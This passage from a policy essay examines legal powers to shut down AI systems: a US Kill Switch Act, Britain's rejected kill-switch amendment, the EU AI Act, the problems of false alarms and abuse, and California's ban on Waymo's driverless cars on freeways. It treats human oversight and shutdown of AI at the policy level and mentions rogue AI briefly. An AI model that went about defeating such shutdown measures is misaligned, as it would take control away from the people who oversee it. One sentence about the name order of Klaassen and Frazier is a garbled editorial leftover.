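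The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Its customers, who might include hospitals, would receive a notice where practicable, but the bill gives them no right of appeal.

A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it would lose far more by defying than by obeying. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year could pay the fine out of each day's revenue.

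When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version or a backup. These provisions take account of the problem of dependence, but the text does not require companies to test their switches or keep them separate from the service, the two practices that make industrial shutdown systems reliable.

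Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it, and runs it on rented servers, and the developer keeps no operational control over the adapted model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the firm would probably earn too little to be covered, while the developer would be covered but unable to stop the firm's copy. The bill allows the Secretary to close this gap by widening the definitions.

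The bill would also not cover most of the automation in an economy. The trading program that ruined Knight Capital, Michigan's fraud detector and the relays in the Spanish grid all cost far less to develop than the bill's $100 million threshold.

### Britain's refusal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an AI kill switch as an amendment to a cyber security bill. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on it, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. According to NEPIC, the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. A minister could therefore act before any damage occurred.

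In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power. He argued that it would give the country a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The British government rejected a call for a "kill switch" to stop rogue AI in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if they remained available or were developed elsewhere.

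That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop an attack from abroad, but it is much weaker when the AI is regulating something in Britain. If a foreign model were mismanaging British water pumps, the water company could disconnect it from the pumps without anyone having to turn it off worldwide. A minister with the power to order this would not need the cooperation of the country where the model ran. The harder question would be whether the company could run the pumps without the model.

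The European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order companies to withdraw high-risk AI systems in certain circumstances. It also requires that operators have a way to interrupt these systems. According to NEPIC's article, it is unclear how such orders would work in practice, particularly for an AI that runs outside the EU and does harm inside it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier Kevin's correct name order is kept here: Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that proposals for an AI kill switch leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when this would be justified. Pressure to legislate is strong, and they cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

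The evidence for a stop will often be weak, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency occurs in one week out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 95 per cent of emergencies but also goes off in 1 per cent of other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks it would give about ten false alarms and one real one, so officials who shut down a system at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. They might accept that error rate for slowing a model for an hour, but not for closing a data centre that hospitals depend on.

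An official could also abuse the power, for example by threatening to shut down a company that had criticised the government or competed with a favoured rival. NEPIC's article reports that American technology companies want a law with objective and transparent rules for using kill switches, because export controls leave room for political pressure. An independent court could prevent some abuse, but requiring it to approve every order in advance would delay urgent ones. The Kill Switch Act avoids this delay by letting the order take effect at once and leaving the court to review it later, which works best when a mistaken stop is easy to reverse.

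Two lawyers, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, argue in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that compulsory switches are an idea from science fiction and bad policy. A compulsory switch could certainly cause a disaster if the wrong person used it. If one command could stop the model behind thousands of hospitals and utilities, an attacker who stole access to that command could cut off all of them. A switch that affects one customer or one task is less attractive to an attacker and does less damage when an official makes a mistake, but officials might need many of them to stop a widespread fault.

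### Taking driverless cars off the freeway

In November 2026 California showed that an authority can restrict an automated system within days. On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

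The department could act so quickly because one company controlled every car. It had also issued Waymo's testing and operating permits, so it only had to add a condition to them and did not need a new law or a prior court order. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo can resume freeway driving only after it provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

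Officials did not need to understand the software, since anyone could see a car in the wrong place. They could also limit the order to freeways and let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week across its markets. Passengers could take a slower route in the same cars or use a freeway with a human driver. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it could work on the fault while the order was in force.

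California has no authority outside the state, but Waymo voluntarily suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. A company with less to lose from another accident might have continued them in Phoenix or Miami.

Waymo and the department had both tried to address the problem before the order. Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country in May 2026 after similar incidents and resumed them in late July with updated software. The department had also imposed earlier restrictions. The fault returned in November, so being able to stop a system quickly does not mean that anyone knows how to repair it. California could let a repair be tried and then stop the cars again because each stop caused so little disruption.

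Even this stop may have done some harm. Waymo says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, some passengers became less safe when they switched to a human driver. The department gave priority to the construction workers, who had not chosen to take part.

A power grid would be harder to restrict in this way. It may have a single licensed operator, but many companies own the generators and relays that keep it stable. An authority could still forbid a particular AI program to switch lines without a person's approval, as a similar measure to the freeway ban. But while drivers can take over from Waymo's software, people are too slow to take over from the grid's automatic frequency controllers.

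A payment system also usually lacks a single operator. Banks, card networks and processing companies share the work, often in several countries and under different authorities. Cash can replace cards for groceries if shops and banks have enough of it, but it is a poor way to pay a large company's wages or settle debts between banks. A fault may be visible only in the companies' own records, whereas a passing driver could film the Waymo car.

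An authority can make a system easier to stop later by setting separate conditions for each task when it first approves the system. For example, it could let a bank use AI to block suspicious transfers, provided the bank keeps its old fraud filter in working order. If the AI began blocking wages, the authority could withdraw permission for that task alone, and the bank could return to the old filter while payments continued.
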